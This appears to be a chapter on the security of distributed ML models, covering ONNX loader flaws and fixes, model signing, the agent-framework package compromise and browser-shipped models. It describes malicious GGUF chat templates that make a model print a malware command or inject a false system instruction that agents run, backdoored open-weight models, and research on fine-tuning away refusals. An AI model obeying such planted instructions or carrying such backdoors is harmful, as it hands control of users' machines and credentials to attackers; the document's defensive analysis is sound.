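ONNX's best-documented loading problem comes from the paths to external data, which are separate files that hold a model's weights. A path can contain "..", which means the folder above, so a loader that doesn't check the path can read files outside the model's folder. It might, for example, load a file of passwords as weights.

ONNX's developers first tried to fix this after a report in 2022, by removing slashes and dots from the beginning of each path. HiddenLayer's *Path sanitization bypass leading to arbitrary read* (2024) explains why that failed. A path could begin with the name of a real subfolder and then lead out of it, and full paths on Windows don't begin with a slash or a dot. The flaw, publicly catalogued as CVE-2024-27318, affected versions 1.4.0 to 1.15.0 of the ONNX package, and version 1.16.0 fixed it. HiddenLayer also reported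 a second flaw at the same time, which could make the package read past the end of a block of memory and copy whatever came next.

The path flaw scored 5.5 out of 10 for severity, partly because the attacker has to persuade someone to load the model, and partly because the flaw only allows files to be read. The attacker still needs a way to get the contents, and may gain nothing if the model runs on a laptop and its output stays there. But if a company uses the model to answer public requests, the attacker can send requests too, and the output could contain the stolen data. A developer might also load the model, save it again with the stolen data inside, and share the new file.

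Version 1.16.0 didn't end the problem, because a path can stay inside the folder and still lead to a file elsewhere. A symbolic link is a small file that redirects to another one, and NVD's *CVE-2026-27489 Detail* describes how ONNX followed such links out of the folder. A hard link is a second name for an existing file. OSV's *CVE-2026-34446* (2026) explains that ONNX's check missed hard links because they look exactly like ordinary files. *ONNX symlink-following and path-traversal arbitrary file write* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a more dangerous variant that allowed attackers to overwrite files as well as read them. Version 1.21.0 fixed all three flaws.

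#### The current defences

ONNX's *External Data Security* sets out four layers of protection for reading external files:

1. The loader works out where the path really leads, following any links, and rejects it if the answer is outside the model's folder.
2. It rejects a path that ends in a symbolic link.
3. It opens the file in a way that refuses links and, where the operating system can't guarantee this, checks afterwards that it has opened the file it approved.
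4. It rejects any file with more than one hard link.

The third layer guards against another program replacing an approved file with a link after the file is checked but before it is opened. Recent versions of Linux, macOS and FreeBSD can check and open the file in a single step, which leaves no time for the swap.

This design is sounder than the one from 2022, which removed suspicious characters and so worked only against tricks the developers had thought of. The new loader checks where the path ends up, however it gets there. It may refuse a legitimate file, for example when two versions of a path differ in capitalization on Windows. Automated tests for links don't run on Windows, so the protection there is less tested.

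An attacker can also choose the position and length that the main file gives for each array. A length of several million gigabytes could make the loader reserve more memory than the computer has. The loader now requires that

start + length ≤ size of the file

An array that starts at byte 200 of a 1,000-byte file can therefore be at most 800 bytes long. The loader also rejects negative numbers, because Python reads the whole file when given a negative length.

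Other software has to implement its own checks. onnx-ir, the ONNX project's library for inspecting and modifying models, checks paths only if the developer has specified a base folder. There is none by default, so a developer who loads a stranger's model and forgets to set one gets no protection. ONNX describes this default as deliberate, because developers who build a model in code choose the paths themselves.

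ONNX Runtime also has its own loader. Aikido's *Microsoft.ML.OnnxRuntime is vulnerable to Path Traversal* (2026) reports that versions 1.21.0 to 1.24.0 of the runtime's .NET package didn't check whether external data was inside the model's folder. Safety (2026), a database of flaws in Python packages, lists every version of the Python package before 1.24.1 as affected, so it seems wise not to trust .NET versions before 1.21.0 either. Version 1.24.1 added the check in February 2026, but the check didn't cover models that a program passes to the runtime as bytes in memory instead of as a file, which apps that decrypt their model before running it often do. ONNX Runtime's *Fix validation for external data paths for models loaded from bytes* corrected this soon afterwards.

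### What the ONNX project promises

The ONNX project published version 1.2 of its security assurance case in August 2026. It states which attacks the ONNX package should withstand and which ones users must handle themselves. It doesn't cover ONNX Runtime or any other company's runtime.

The ONNX project aims to ensure that parsing an untrusted file can't make the package read or write the wrong part of memory. It has the same aim for three tools that people use on models before running them: the model checker, the converter between operator versions, and shape inference, which works out the size of every array in the graph. The project also promises that external data paths will not lead outside the model's folder.

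Users have to protect themselves against files that exhaust the computer's memory or processor time. Loading a file doesn't run the model checker, so users also have to do that themselves. The package includes a simple runtime, the reference implementation, which shows how each operator should behave. The project does not yet consider it safe for untrusted models in production, so a developer shouldn't use it to test a suspicious file.

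These promises define what the developers will treat as a bug, but bugs still occur. Rapid7 lists a flaw in shape inference that could make versions up to 1.21.x read outside the proper block of memory, which shouldn't happen under the assurance case. A patch exists, but more flaws are likely to turn up because the project describes its fuzzing for such errors as early-stage.

A fixed list of operators limits what a model can do, but the operators can have bugs too. One of ONNX Runtime's operators selects items from an array by their position. The runtime checked whether the position was too high but not whether it was negative, so it could read memory from before the start of the array. According to Aikido's *onnxruntime-c is vulnerable to Out-of-bound read* (2026), version 1.24.2 fixed this. An attacker might not need to supply the model, because in some models the position comes from the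 user's input.

### The Phrack article on ONNX Runtime

In March 2026, G. Cherubin and colleagues noticed that an ONNX model could make ONNX Runtime read from any file path or memory address without validation. This account comes from the opening of Cherubin's article "Backdoor attacks against Machine Learning IRL", as quoted by Hermes (2026) in *The Inference Engine Goes Dark*, an AI-written blog post. The article is in issue 73 of the hacker magazine Phrack, whose *Introduction* gives the release date as 17 November 2026.

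Reading from a chosen memory address may be worse than reading a chosen file, because a running server keeps passwords and other people's requests in memory, and some of this is never written to disk. As with the flaw from 2024, an attacker also needs a way to get the data out. According to Hermes, the article acknowledges this and then uses the flaw inside a backdoored language model. Küchler and colleagues studied graph backdoors that move data between requests by a different method. Together, the two lines of work suggest that a company shouldn't treat file reading and hidden model behaviour as separate risks.

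It is unclear which versions of ONNX Runtime have this flaw and which release fixes it. Microsoft added its check on file paths in February, a month before the researchers noticed the problem. They may have been using an older version, or they may have found a route that the February fix missed. That fix concerned file paths and may not have affected memory addresses, so upgrading to 1.24.1 may not be enough.

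ONNX Runtime's source code disappeared from GitHub on the evening the issue came out. KIberblick's *ONNX Runtime ist von GitHub verschwunden* (2026) found no explanation the next morning, and nobody has shown that the two events are connected.

### Malware inside GGUF files

The flaws above are mistakes in software, but attackers can also hide malware in a model file that loads normally. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November, which found five malicious models in GGUF format. By the following day, they had 2,428 downloads in total. The "victims" in the title are downloads, and one person can download a model several times or never open it.

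Five is about one for every 650,000 repositories. The scan could find only the kinds of attack it looked for, so the true number may be higher.

Two of the models came from an account named Mir2k. Each had a Windows remote-control program attached after the weights. A GGUF file begins with a table that lists the location of each array, and runtimes ignore anything after the final array. The program therefore doesn't affect the model and can't start by itself. In the second model, the program was also compressed, which hid it from antivirus software that looks for known patterns.

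To get users to start the program, the attacker used the chat template, a short script in the file that formats conversations for the model. The template added an instruction, invisible in the chat window, for the model to begin every answer with a command. Running that command would extract the program from the model file and start it. The attacker added the instruction on 26 November, after uploading the models, so people who had downloaded them earlier had the hidden program but not the instruction that made the model show the command.

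A second attacker, timdedid, targeted AI agents that can run commands. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. An agent may obey such an instruction without showing it to anyone, so this version can work even on users who would never run an unfamiliar command themselves. Other researchers had already demonstrated poisoned chat templates in the laboratory, but Düzgün found no earlier public report of a template combined with a program attached to the same file.

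#### Would this work with other formats?

A safetensors file can't have a program attached in this way, because the loader rejects a file unless its arrays fill it exactly. The ONNX package keeps fields it doesn't recognize, so an ONNX file could contain extra data and still load. Even a safetensors file can hide data, since malware can fit into the least important bits of the weights themselves, as *EvilModel* showed in 2021. In all these cases, the hidden program does nothing until something outside the model extracts it.

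Like GGUF models, safetensors and PyTorch models usually have a chat template, but theirs is in a separate file. An ONNX language model may come with the same file. Someone who checks only the weights and the graph would miss the template.

Programs that read GGUF files have had memory errors much like those in ONNX's software. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reported ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, the most common of these programs. Many people run language models at home with Ollama, which had a flaw that leaked its memory when it processed a GGUF file, according to *Bleeding Llama* (Suiche, 2026), a guest post by an AI agent. ONNX's developers don't seem unusually careless by comparison. Any program that reads strangers' files in a complicated format is likely to have such flaws.

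### What a browser's sandbox blocks

The same malicious file can be far less dangerous in a web page than on a server:

| Attack | In a web page | On a server or in a desktop program |
|---|---|---|
| Code in a pickle file | ONNX Runtime Web doesn't load pickle files | The code runs with the user's permissions |
| Path outside the model's folder | The page can't open the visitor's files | The loader may read or overwrite files if it lacks the fixes |
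| Reading the wrong memory | WebAssembly confines it to the runtime's own memory | It may reach passwords or other people's requests |
| Exhausting memory or processor time | The page may freeze or crash | The service may stop for everyone |
| A command for the user to run | The sandbox doesn't help | Nothing in the runtime prevents it |

The sandbox is most effective against the path flaws, since a path to a password file leads nowhere.

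Memory errors are a partial exception, because the runtime's memory contains whatever the visitor has typed, such as the medical history in the Delphi 2M example. A faulty operator could copy part of it into the model's output. The output normally stays on the visitor's screen, so this matters only if the page sends it somewhere. With WebGPU, bugs in the graphics driver are another risk.

The sandbox can't stop a visitor from copying a command out of a chat window and running it on their own computer. The Mir2k command probably wouldn't work here, because it looks for the model as a file on disk and a browser keeps downloads in its own storage. But a command that fetches malware from the internet would work just as well as it would in a desktop program. A similar problem arises if a page passes the model's answers to an agent with access to the computer, because the agent's permissions then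 matter more than the page's.

Servers and desktop programs have no such protection unless the developer provides it. A runtime can usually open any file the person or service running it can open, and a server often holds the keys to a company's databases. The developer can imitate the browser by running the model in a separate process that can read only the model's folder and can't connect to the internet. This would contain most file-reading flaws, including ones nobody has found yet. It would not protect the requests the process handles, because the model needs those in memory to answer them.

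## From 2025: signing models and securing the software that runs them

Someone who downloads a model can't tell by looking at it whether a distributor has changed a weight, but a cryptographic signature can reveal this. Software publishers have signed programs for decades, and since 2025 there has been a common method for signing models too. The runtime also needs protection, because a malicious runtime can read the user's input and change the answers even if the model is genuine.

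### From a hash to a signature

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. Changing one bit of a file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to make a second file that matches the hash of an existing one. Two people can therefore check that they have the same 2 GB file by comparing 64 characters.

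Take the small network y = ReLU(Wx + b) again, and suppose the developer exports it with external data. The main file, model.onnx, has the three nodes, and weights.bin has the six learned numbers. Signing and checking the model takes six steps:

1. The developer hashes both files, along with anything else that affects the answers, such as a chat template or the code for a custom operator.
2. They write a manifest, which lists the name and hash of every file.
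3. They sign the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only they have.
4. They publish the files, the manifest and the signature.
5. The recipient checks the signature with the developer's public key, which can check signatures but can't make them.
6. The recipient hashes the downloaded files and loads the model only if every hash matches the manifest and no file is missing.

The toy version of RSA from the section on protecting models illustrates steps 3 and 5. Its public operation was to cube a number, divide by 33 and keep the remainder. Raising the result to the seventh power and again keeping the remainder after dividing by 33 reverses this, and 7 is the private key. If the manifest's hash is 4, the developer calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16, and publishes 16 as the signature. The recipient cubes 16 to get 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4, the same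 as the hash.

If an attacker changes the manifest so that its hash becomes 5, the old signature no longer matches. The attacker then needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33, and without the private key they have to search for it. Trying all 33 candidates takes a minute, but with real keys the search is infeasible.

The recipient must get the public key from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. They also have to load the same bytes they hashed, so that nobody can swap a file between hashing and loading.

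### Why the signature has to cover every file

It might seem enough to sign the weights, since they are nearly all of the model, or to sign the graph, since it determines what the model does. Neither is enough. In the example, weights.bin holds W in bytes 0 to 15 and b in bytes 16 to 23, and model.onnx records those positions. For x = (1, 2), the network should give (0, 3). An attacker could make either of these changes:

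| Change | Output | If only model.onnx has a signature | If only weights.bin has a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 3) | Passes | Passes |
| In weights.bin, 0.5 becomes −5 | (0, 0) | Passes | Fails |
| In model.onnx, b starts at byte 8 instead of 16 | (0, 4.5) | Fails | Passes |

The last change doesn't alter any of the learned numbers. The runtime reads the second row of W, (3, 0.5), instead of b. Adding that to (−3, 4) gives (0, 4.5). An attacker who can edit the graph could also add a backdoor.

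If a publisher signs the two files separately, a new graph and old weights may both have valid signatures but not belong together. A manifest prevents this because one signature covers the whole combination. ONNX's optional fingerprint for external data could also tie the weights to the graph, but it uses the older SHA-1 hash function. Researchers showed in 2017 that two different files can have the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest publisher could prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint.

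Even a complete manifest doesn't show that a model is current. If version 1 has a dangerous fault and version 2 corrects it, the signature on version 1 remains valid, and an attacker can keep distributing the old files. The manifest can include a version number, but the recipient's software has to store the newest one it has received and reject anything older.

### OpenSSF Model Signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer, the company that reported ONNX's path flaw, helped develop it. OpenSSF Model Signing treats a model as a folder of files in any format. It hashes the files and puts a manifest of the hashes and the signature in one additional file. An ONNX model with external data therefore needs no special treatment, and a runtime without signature support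 can still open it.

Developers can sign with their own key or a company certificate, but keys are easy to lose and valuable to steal. The tool also works with Sigstore, a free service that lets developers sign with an identity instead of a long-lived key. The developer logs in with an existing account, or an automated build job proves which project it belongs to. Sigstore then issues a certificate that is valid for about ten minutes, and the computer signs the manifest with a temporary key and discards the key. A public log records each signature, so publishers can watch for ones they didn't make.

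The recipient has to specify whose signature they expect, because an attacker can sign a tampered model with their own account and produce a valid signature. Verification fails only if the recipient's software checks that the signer is the original publisher.

Nvidia has signed the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since 2025. It is unclear how many other publishers do this, or how many of their users check the signatures. ONNX Runtime doesn't check for a signature when it loads a model, so developers have to verify it separately, and they get no error if they forget.

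### A hash list from the same place as the model

The ONNX package includes ONNX Hub, a function that downloads ready-made models by name. It compares each model's SHA-256 hash with a list. This resembles steps 2 and 6 above, but Rudneva points out in *ONNX `silent=True` Disables Security Checks, Exposing ML Models to Supply Chain Attacks* that the list is unsigned and comes from the same repository as the models. An attacker who takes over the repository can replace a model and put the new hash in the list, and the check will pass.

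The hash still detects a damaged download, or tampering by an attacker who can change the model but not the list. It can't show that the model is the one its publisher released, because an attacker may have supplied both the model and the hash it is checked against.

The catalogued flaw, CVE-2026-28500, concerns an ONNX Hub option named "silent". ONNX Hub normally warns users and asks for confirmation before it downloads from a repository other than the ONNX project's own, but the silent option turns off both the warning and the request. Automated builds often use the option because nobody is there to respond. Rudneva rates the flaw's severity at 9.1 out of 10 and lists versions up to 1.20.1 as affected, with no patch available when she wrote.

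In some places her article says that the option also skips the hash check, and in others that the check runs and passes. This makes little difference if an attacker has taken over the repository, because a forged list would pass the check anyway. She also describes a model sending personal data to the attacker's server during inference, which is doubtful because no standard ONNX operator can contact a server.

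Switching `silent` off is sensible, but it doesn't address the larger problem of an attacker taking over the ONNX project's own repository, because no warning would appear in that case. A signature would help, provided the private key was stored somewhere else. Without waiting for signatures, developers can hash the model when they test it and store the hash with their own code. Checking the hash at build time proves that the build still uses the file they tested, though not that the file was genuine.

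### What a browser can check

Browsers have a built-in integrity check. A page's HTML can include the expected hash of a script, and the browser won't run the script if the hash doesn't match. The page's JavaScript can request the same check for other files it fetches, including models.

Suppose a hospital's website runs Delphi 2M but stores the ONNX file with a separate hosting company. The page can specify the expected hash when it fetches the file, then pass the verified bytes to ONNX Runtime Web. If someone at the hosting company changes a weight, the fetch fails and the model never runs. The page has to check any external data in the same way. If the page gives the runtime only the model's address, the runtime downloads the file itself without the check. The runtime's WebAssembly code also needs checking, because it is a separate file that the loading script's hash doesn't cover.

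This protects visitors from the hosting company but not from whoever controls the hospital's web server. That person can change the model and the expected hash together, as an attacker could in ONNX Hub. Browsers can also check signatures, but the page would supply both the code for the check and the public key, so an attacker could delete the check or replace the key. An encrypted connection doesn't help, since it only shows that the page came from the hospital's server.

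To detect such a swap, someone other than the site has to know what the page should contain. Meta tried this for WhatsApp's web version in 2022 with Code Verify, a browser extension that hashes the page's code and compares the result with a hash held by another company, Cloudflare. An extension or installed app could check a model in a similar way, because its own code isn't downloaded again with each visit. Visitors would have to install it first, which removes much of the convenience of a web page.

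### A genuine signature on a malicious file

A signature shows who issued a file, not whether the file is safe. A publisher who plants a backdoor can sign the model, and an honest publisher whose compiler adds one will sign it without knowing.

Attackers can also get a legitimate project to publish their files. Microsoft (2026) describes a July 2026 attack on AsyncAPI, an open-source project that distributes its software through npm, the main site for JavaScript packages. AsyncAPI used trusted publishing, which lets a project's automated build job release packages without a stored password. Once the attacker could add code to the project, Microsoft writes, "trusted publishing became the delivery mechanism". A check of where those packages came from would have traced them to the real AsyncAPI project.

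Microsoft couldn't establish how the attacker got in. The records show that a build job with a known weakness processed the attacker's code and that changes later arrived through the project's own bot account, but not how the attacker obtained the bot's credential. Someone had demonstrated the weakness on 29 April, and a proposal from 17 May to separate untrusted code from the project's secrets was still under review when the attack happened.

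The same could happen to a model if a build job exports and signs it automatically, because anyone who gets code into that job can have a tampered model signed. A publisher can reduce the risk by testing the exported file before signing it on a separate machine, and by requiring a person to approve each signature. These steps don't remove a backdoor that was in the model before the export.

### The attack on agent-framework

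Developers usually install a runtime as a package, so an attacker who can publish packages in its maker's name can reach everyone who updates. On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's Python package for building AI agents, in Microsoft's name. Version 1.26.1 appeared on PyPI, the public site for Python packages, at 20:35 UTC, and version 1.26.2 at 21:08. Both were gone by about 21:30, according to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis from the security company Wiz.

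The malicious versions installed a small file that Python processes every time it starts, so a program could trigger the attack without using agent-framework. Applications kept working normally. The code collected passwords and access tokens, including tokens for GitHub, Hugging Face and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) warns that removing the package could run the code again, because the usual uninstall command starts Python.

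The damage was probably limited. At about 41,000 downloads a week, or 244 an hour, the two versions may have had around 220 downloads between them, and fewer if many users had locked their software to an older version. The attacker collected the stolen data through a free web service that accepts no more than 100 requests, and according to Read, it captured at most 50. One computer could send several requests, so the data may have come from fewer than 50 victims, but each request could contain working credentials for a company's cloud account.

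A thief with a stolen Hugging Face token that allows uploads can replace the publisher's models on the publisher's own page. A signature would expose the replacement unless the thief could also sign. Version 1.26.2 requested identity tokens from GitHub's build service that can be exchanged for access to Azure. Sigstore also accepts identity tokens from that service, so similar code inside a signing job could request one and sign a model in the publisher's name. Nothing suggests that this attacker tried to sign a model.

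#### Would a check of origin have stopped it?

Anyone who checked Microsoft's repository would have found no version 1.26.1. Genuine releases came with a source archive and a matching version of the framework's core package, but this one had neither. Read concludes that someone may have built it outside the normal process and uploaded it directly. If so, a user who required proof that the package came from Microsoft's own build job would have rejected it, although the same rule would have accepted the AsyncAPI packages.

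How the attacker gained the right to publish is unknown. OpenNET's *Вредоносные выпуски PyPI-пакета agent-framework, развиваемого Microsoft. Отключение git-репозитория ONNX Runtime* (2026) suggests that a developer's account was compromised, and SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) highlights a maintainer account created on the day of the attack. KBY Technologies notes that the second malicious version appeared after the first was withdrawn, so the withdrawal had not ended the attacker's access.

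On 25 November, Microsoft wrote in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026) that both versions were uploaded without authorization and that the malicious code was never in the repository. Version 1.26.0 and earlier are unaffected, and Microsoft advises users to stay on 1.26.0 for now. Anyone who installed a malicious version should replace every credential the computer could reach and rebuild the computer from a clean copy. The repository was still closed, with no date for reopening.

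### ONNX Runtime disappears from GitHub

On the same evening as the attack, at least eight of Microsoft's ONNX Runtime repositories became unreachable on GitHub. They included the main source code, the extensions, the examples and the package for Apple's Swift language. KIberblick checked the next morning which ways of getting the software still worked:

| What a developer wanted to do | Result on 18 November |
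|---|---|
| Install the Python or .NET package | Worked, up to version 1.32.0 |
| Install the browser package, onnxruntime-web | Worked, up to version 1.31.1 |
| Download a finished build from GitHub | Failed |
| Copy the source code or build from it | Failed |
| Install the Swift package from GitHub | Failed |
| Install onnxruntime-node on 64-bit Linux | The package's GPU download failed, sometimes without an error |

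Web pages that already had a copy of ONNX Runtime Web were unaffected. The worst problems came from onnxruntime-node, which runs models in JavaScript outside the browser. It fetches its GPU version from GitHub during installation. When the download failed and the package was an optional part of a larger program, npm left it out and reported success. One program, ShieldCortex, lost its Hugging Face component this way, and its users found out only when they ran it. KIberblick lists a setting that skips the GPU download, which is enough for anyone who runs models on the CPU.

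#### What is known about the cause

Microsoft told the news site The Register that it had "made some repositories private while we investigate malicious content", according to KBY Technologies. The Register found both agent-framework and ONNX Runtime offline, but neither Microsoft nor the researchers who studied the malware had linked it to ONNX Runtime. Taylor's statement on 25 November doesn't mention ONNX Runtime.

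OpenNET suggests that a compromised developer may have had access to both projects, or that the closure may have been related to the Phrack article on ONNX Runtime published that day. The second explanation seems less likely, because OpenNET also reports that in June, version 1.27.0 fixed the flaw the article describes. Hiding the source code five months later would have protected few people who had kept their software up to date.

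Microsoft most plausibly closed the ONNX Runtime repository as a precaution. It said that it was closing repositories, and agent-framework's closed on the same evening. There was also a precedent earlier in 2026, when Microsoft restored 73 repositories after a security incident and declared them safe, as Windows Report's *Microsoft Restores 73 GitHub Repositories After Security Incident Linked to Miasma Attack* describes. But several of Microsoft's other AI projects stayed online in November, so there must have been a specific reason for closing ONNX Runtime's repository, which Microsoft hasn't given.

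On 18 November, KIberblick found no sign that the published packages had been tampered with, but it also found no assurance from Microsoft that they were safe. The newest Python package dates from 13 November, four days before the attack on agent-framework. This is mildly reassuring, though the date would mean little if an attacker had gained access earlier. Because the source code was offline, outsiders couldn't rebuild the package and compare it with the published version.

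A malicious release of ONNX Runtime would reach far more people than agent-framework did. According to OpenNET, ONNX Runtime's Python package is downloaded 140 million times a month. If a malicious version stayed up for 55 minutes and every download fetched it, roughly 180,000 copies would be downloaded. Many downloads come from automated builds, which often use a fixed version, so the real number would be smaller. A malicious browser version could also reach people who have never installed anything. The browser's sandbox would keep it from accessing their files, but it could read whatever they gave the model.

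### Fixing the runtime's version

Developers can avoid most sudden bad releases with a lockfile, which works like a model's manifest: it lists the exact version of every package a program uses and can include each package's hash. A build with a lockfile from 16 November would not have installed agent-framework 1.26.1, while a build set to use the newest version could have. According to Taylor, the main ways users may have received the malicious code were missing version pins and automatic updates.

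A lockfile's hash for onnxruntime-node covers the package but not the GPU files that the package downloads during installation. The developer has to check those files separately or store a verified copy. A lockfile also keeps old flaws in place. Someone who pinned ONNX Runtime to 1.24.0 for safety would still have a version that let malicious models read files outside their own folder.

Waiting a few days before accepting a new release is a reasonable compromise. Both malicious versions of agent-framework disappeared within an hour, so even a one-day delay would have avoided them. The wait also delays security fixes, so a developer may want to make an exception when a fix addresses a flaw that attackers are already using. Waiting doesn't protect against malicious code that nobody notices during the delay.

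Companies that kept their own copies of the runtime could continue building after the repositories vanished. Others used copies posted by strangers, which KIberblick advises against because nobody had checked them against the original. A developer who had recorded the hash of an official release before 17 November could do that check in seconds, and if the hashes matched, it would not matter who had supplied the copy.

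## By 2026: what a developer can still control after shipping a model

A signature lets people check that a file came from its developer, but it doesn't let the developer correct the file or take it back. A developer's control after release depends mostly on where the model runs. Besides running on a server or in a web page that supplies its own ONNX file, a model can now run in Google's Chrome browser, which can download a language model, keep it up to date and let web pages use it.

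### A model that comes with the browser

Chrome's model is Gemini Nano, a small model in Google's Gemini family. Google has offered it since 2024 for detecting scams and for letting websites process text without sending it to a server, according to Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*.

The download usually starts when a page first asks for something like a summary. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that Chrome then runs a test shader to measure the graphics processor's speed and picks a version with, for example, 4 billion or 2 billion weights. The page sends text to the model and gets text back, but never handles the file. The file is about 4 GB, and Android Authority reports that the computer needs about 20 GB free before Chrome will install it.

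Chrome looks for a new version of the model each time the browser starts. If it finds one, it downloads the whole model in the background and keeps using the old one until the download finishes. At 50 megabits a second, 4 GB takes about 11 minutes. Some functions also use an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and Chrome checks for new adapters every day. Chrome deletes the model, even if a page is using it, when the disk is nearly full, when an employer's policy turns the feature off, or when the user hasn't met Google's conditions for 30 days.

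A website's developer gives up a lot of control in exchange for not having to supply a model. The page's script can't find out which version is installed, so the developer can't tell whether the site is still using the model it was tested with. Users don't have full control either. According to a report relayed by 9to5Google (2026), a model file that a user deletes by hand will come back unless they also turn off on-device AI in Chrome's settings.

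| | Provider's server | File served by a web page | Model supplied by the browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can update it? | The provider, at once | The site's developer, when people next load the page | The browser's maker, when people next start the browser |
| Who can withdraw it? | The provider | The site's developer can stop serving it but can't delete saved copies | The browser's maker, an employer or the user, except for saved copies |
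| Who can log misuse? | The provider | Nobody, unless the page sends the inputs back | Nobody, unless the page or browser sends the inputs back |
| Who can limit use? | The provider, for example by account | The developer can limit who downloads it, but not what they do with it | The browser's maker can limit what pages do, but not what the device's owner does with the file |
| Where can a safety filter run? | On the server, out of users' reach | In the page, where a visitor can remove it | In the browser, where pages can't remove it but the device's owner can avoid it |

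The browser's maker has nearly as much power over websites as a server's operator would, because a page can reach the model only through the functions the browser provides. It has much less power over the device's owner, who can copy Gemini Nano's weights to another folder because they are in an ordinary file called weights.bin. Using that copy outside Chrome may take some work, but Chrome won't update or delete it.

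### A harmful flaw found after release

Suppose a developer learns that its small language model for answering questions about medicines describes a dangerous combination of two drugs as safe. In the past month, 100,000 people have used the model.

If the model runs on a server, the developer can replace it or block questions about the two drugs, and the next person to ask gets a safe answer. If the server keeps logs and users have accounts, the developer can also find out who has already asked about the combination and warn them. If the model runs anywhere else, the developer would have to collect the questions separately to do this.

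If a web page serves the model, the developer uploads a corrected file and changes the page to request it. Without the change to the page, a script that finds the old model in the browser's cache may keep using it. The cached model runs only when someone opens the page, so people who never return to the site won't run it again. A nurse who uses the page offline will keep getting the dangerous answer until they reconnect. The developer doesn't know who asked about the drugs, so the best available warning is a notice on the page.

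If the model comes with the browser, the website's developer can't repair it. They can report the flaw to Google and switch off the feature on their own site in the meantime. Once Google releases a new version, Chrome installs it after the next restart, so someone who leaves their browser open for two weeks may run the faulty model for that long. The page can't check the model's version number and refuse to use an old one. It could test the model with the dangerous question and check the answer, which is clumsy but would often work. Google's list of reasons for deleting the model doesn't include a safety recall, though Google could presumably replace a faulty model through an update.

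Under all three arrangements, a correction eventually reaches nearly everyone who uses the model in the ordinary way. The arrangements differ in how long that takes and in how many copies exist elsewhere. If 50 of the 100,000 people saved the web page's ONNX file or built it into their own products, the developer can only publish a correction and hope they read it.

Most of those 50 would probably want a correction, because the flaw could hurt them or their customers. But if the flaw is that the model helps people do harm, for example by writing convincing messages for fraudsters, the people who saved it may have done so because of the flaw and would have no reason to replace it.

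### Safeguards outside the weights

Companies that run language models on servers add safeguards that aren't in the weights. A filter may check each question and answer, the system may add instructions that the user can't see, and staff may close the accounts of people who break the rules. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that a provider's refusal rules, terms of service and usage logs don't carry over when people run a model locally.

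A developer can put a filter in the web page or in the ONNX graph, and either works for ordinary visitors. But anyone who has the file can run it without the page and use standard tools to remove the filter's nodes from the graph. The skin classifier's darkness test can be bypassed in the same ways, whether the developer writes it in JavaScript or exports it correctly as an If node.

### Safeguards trained into the weights

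Developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests. This safeguard ships with the model and is harder to delete than a node in its graph. But someone with the weights can undo the refusals with a fairly small amount of further training. Refusal training mostly teaches a model not to use knowledge it still has, so an attacker doesn't need to teach it anything new.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how well models' refusals survive tampering. They took 21 models with freely available weights, most of them small enough to run on a good home computer, and applied nine kinds of tampering with many settings. A scoring program rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on how fully and convincingly the model complied. The researchers counted only versions that had lost no more than a tenth of their score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge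 and reasoning, because a badly degraded model is of little use to an attacker.

Every model was vulnerable to at least one kind of tampering. The worst score for each was above 0.74, and undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer, and a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 reached 0.93. Retraining on harmless material also weakened refusals, though less, so a developer who adapts a model to answer gardening questions may unintentionally make it less safe.

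#### Attempts to make refusals last

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had strengthened against this. One method, TAR, simulates an attacker's retraining during the model's original training and adjusts the weights so that the refusals survive. It lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the strengthened model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the original. Another method, CRL, kept the model's abilities but lowered the worst score by just 0.01.

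Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defences on three models. Four made almost no difference to the harmfulness of the two models that had received safety training. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, about what guessing would give on a ten-choice test, and those models still complied with most harmful requests after an attack.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack that used little training and very little harmful data. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster against it, the score for one model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. The same defence did little against the full attack. It might therefore help against careless retraining or someone who gives up quickly, but a determined attacker can train for longer. *TamperBench* cites a review that found a similar gap. Inventors often reported that their defences withstood thousands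 of training steps, while outside testers broke the best ones within several hundred. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) is about why these defences erode as training continues.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is a more promising approach. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts, but could still use the information if someone included it in a question. *TamperBench* didn't test this approach. Filtering the data suits narrow technical subjects better than fraud or harassment, which need no special knowledge.

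#### Altered copies in circulation

People can download models with the refusals already removed. *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (Schneier, 2026) quotes security researchers who say that Hugging Face has such copies of most popular open models. The researchers' main concern is that whoever altered a model could also have added a backdoor. They built a backdoor into a model with 1.5 billion weights, small enough for a browser, and then into a larger one that leaked passwords and keys from a programmer's project when triggered. Someone who downloads an unrestricted copy may therefore be giving a stranger the control that the original developer lost.

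### How much does lost control matter?

#### The case that it matters little

Models that fit in a web page are small, and many models of the same size are already public. Someone who wants help with a crime gains little from a web page's summarizer if they can download an unrestricted model of similar ability. Keeping the summarizer on a server would therefore barely hinder the criminal, and it would reduce the privacy of the summarizer's users.

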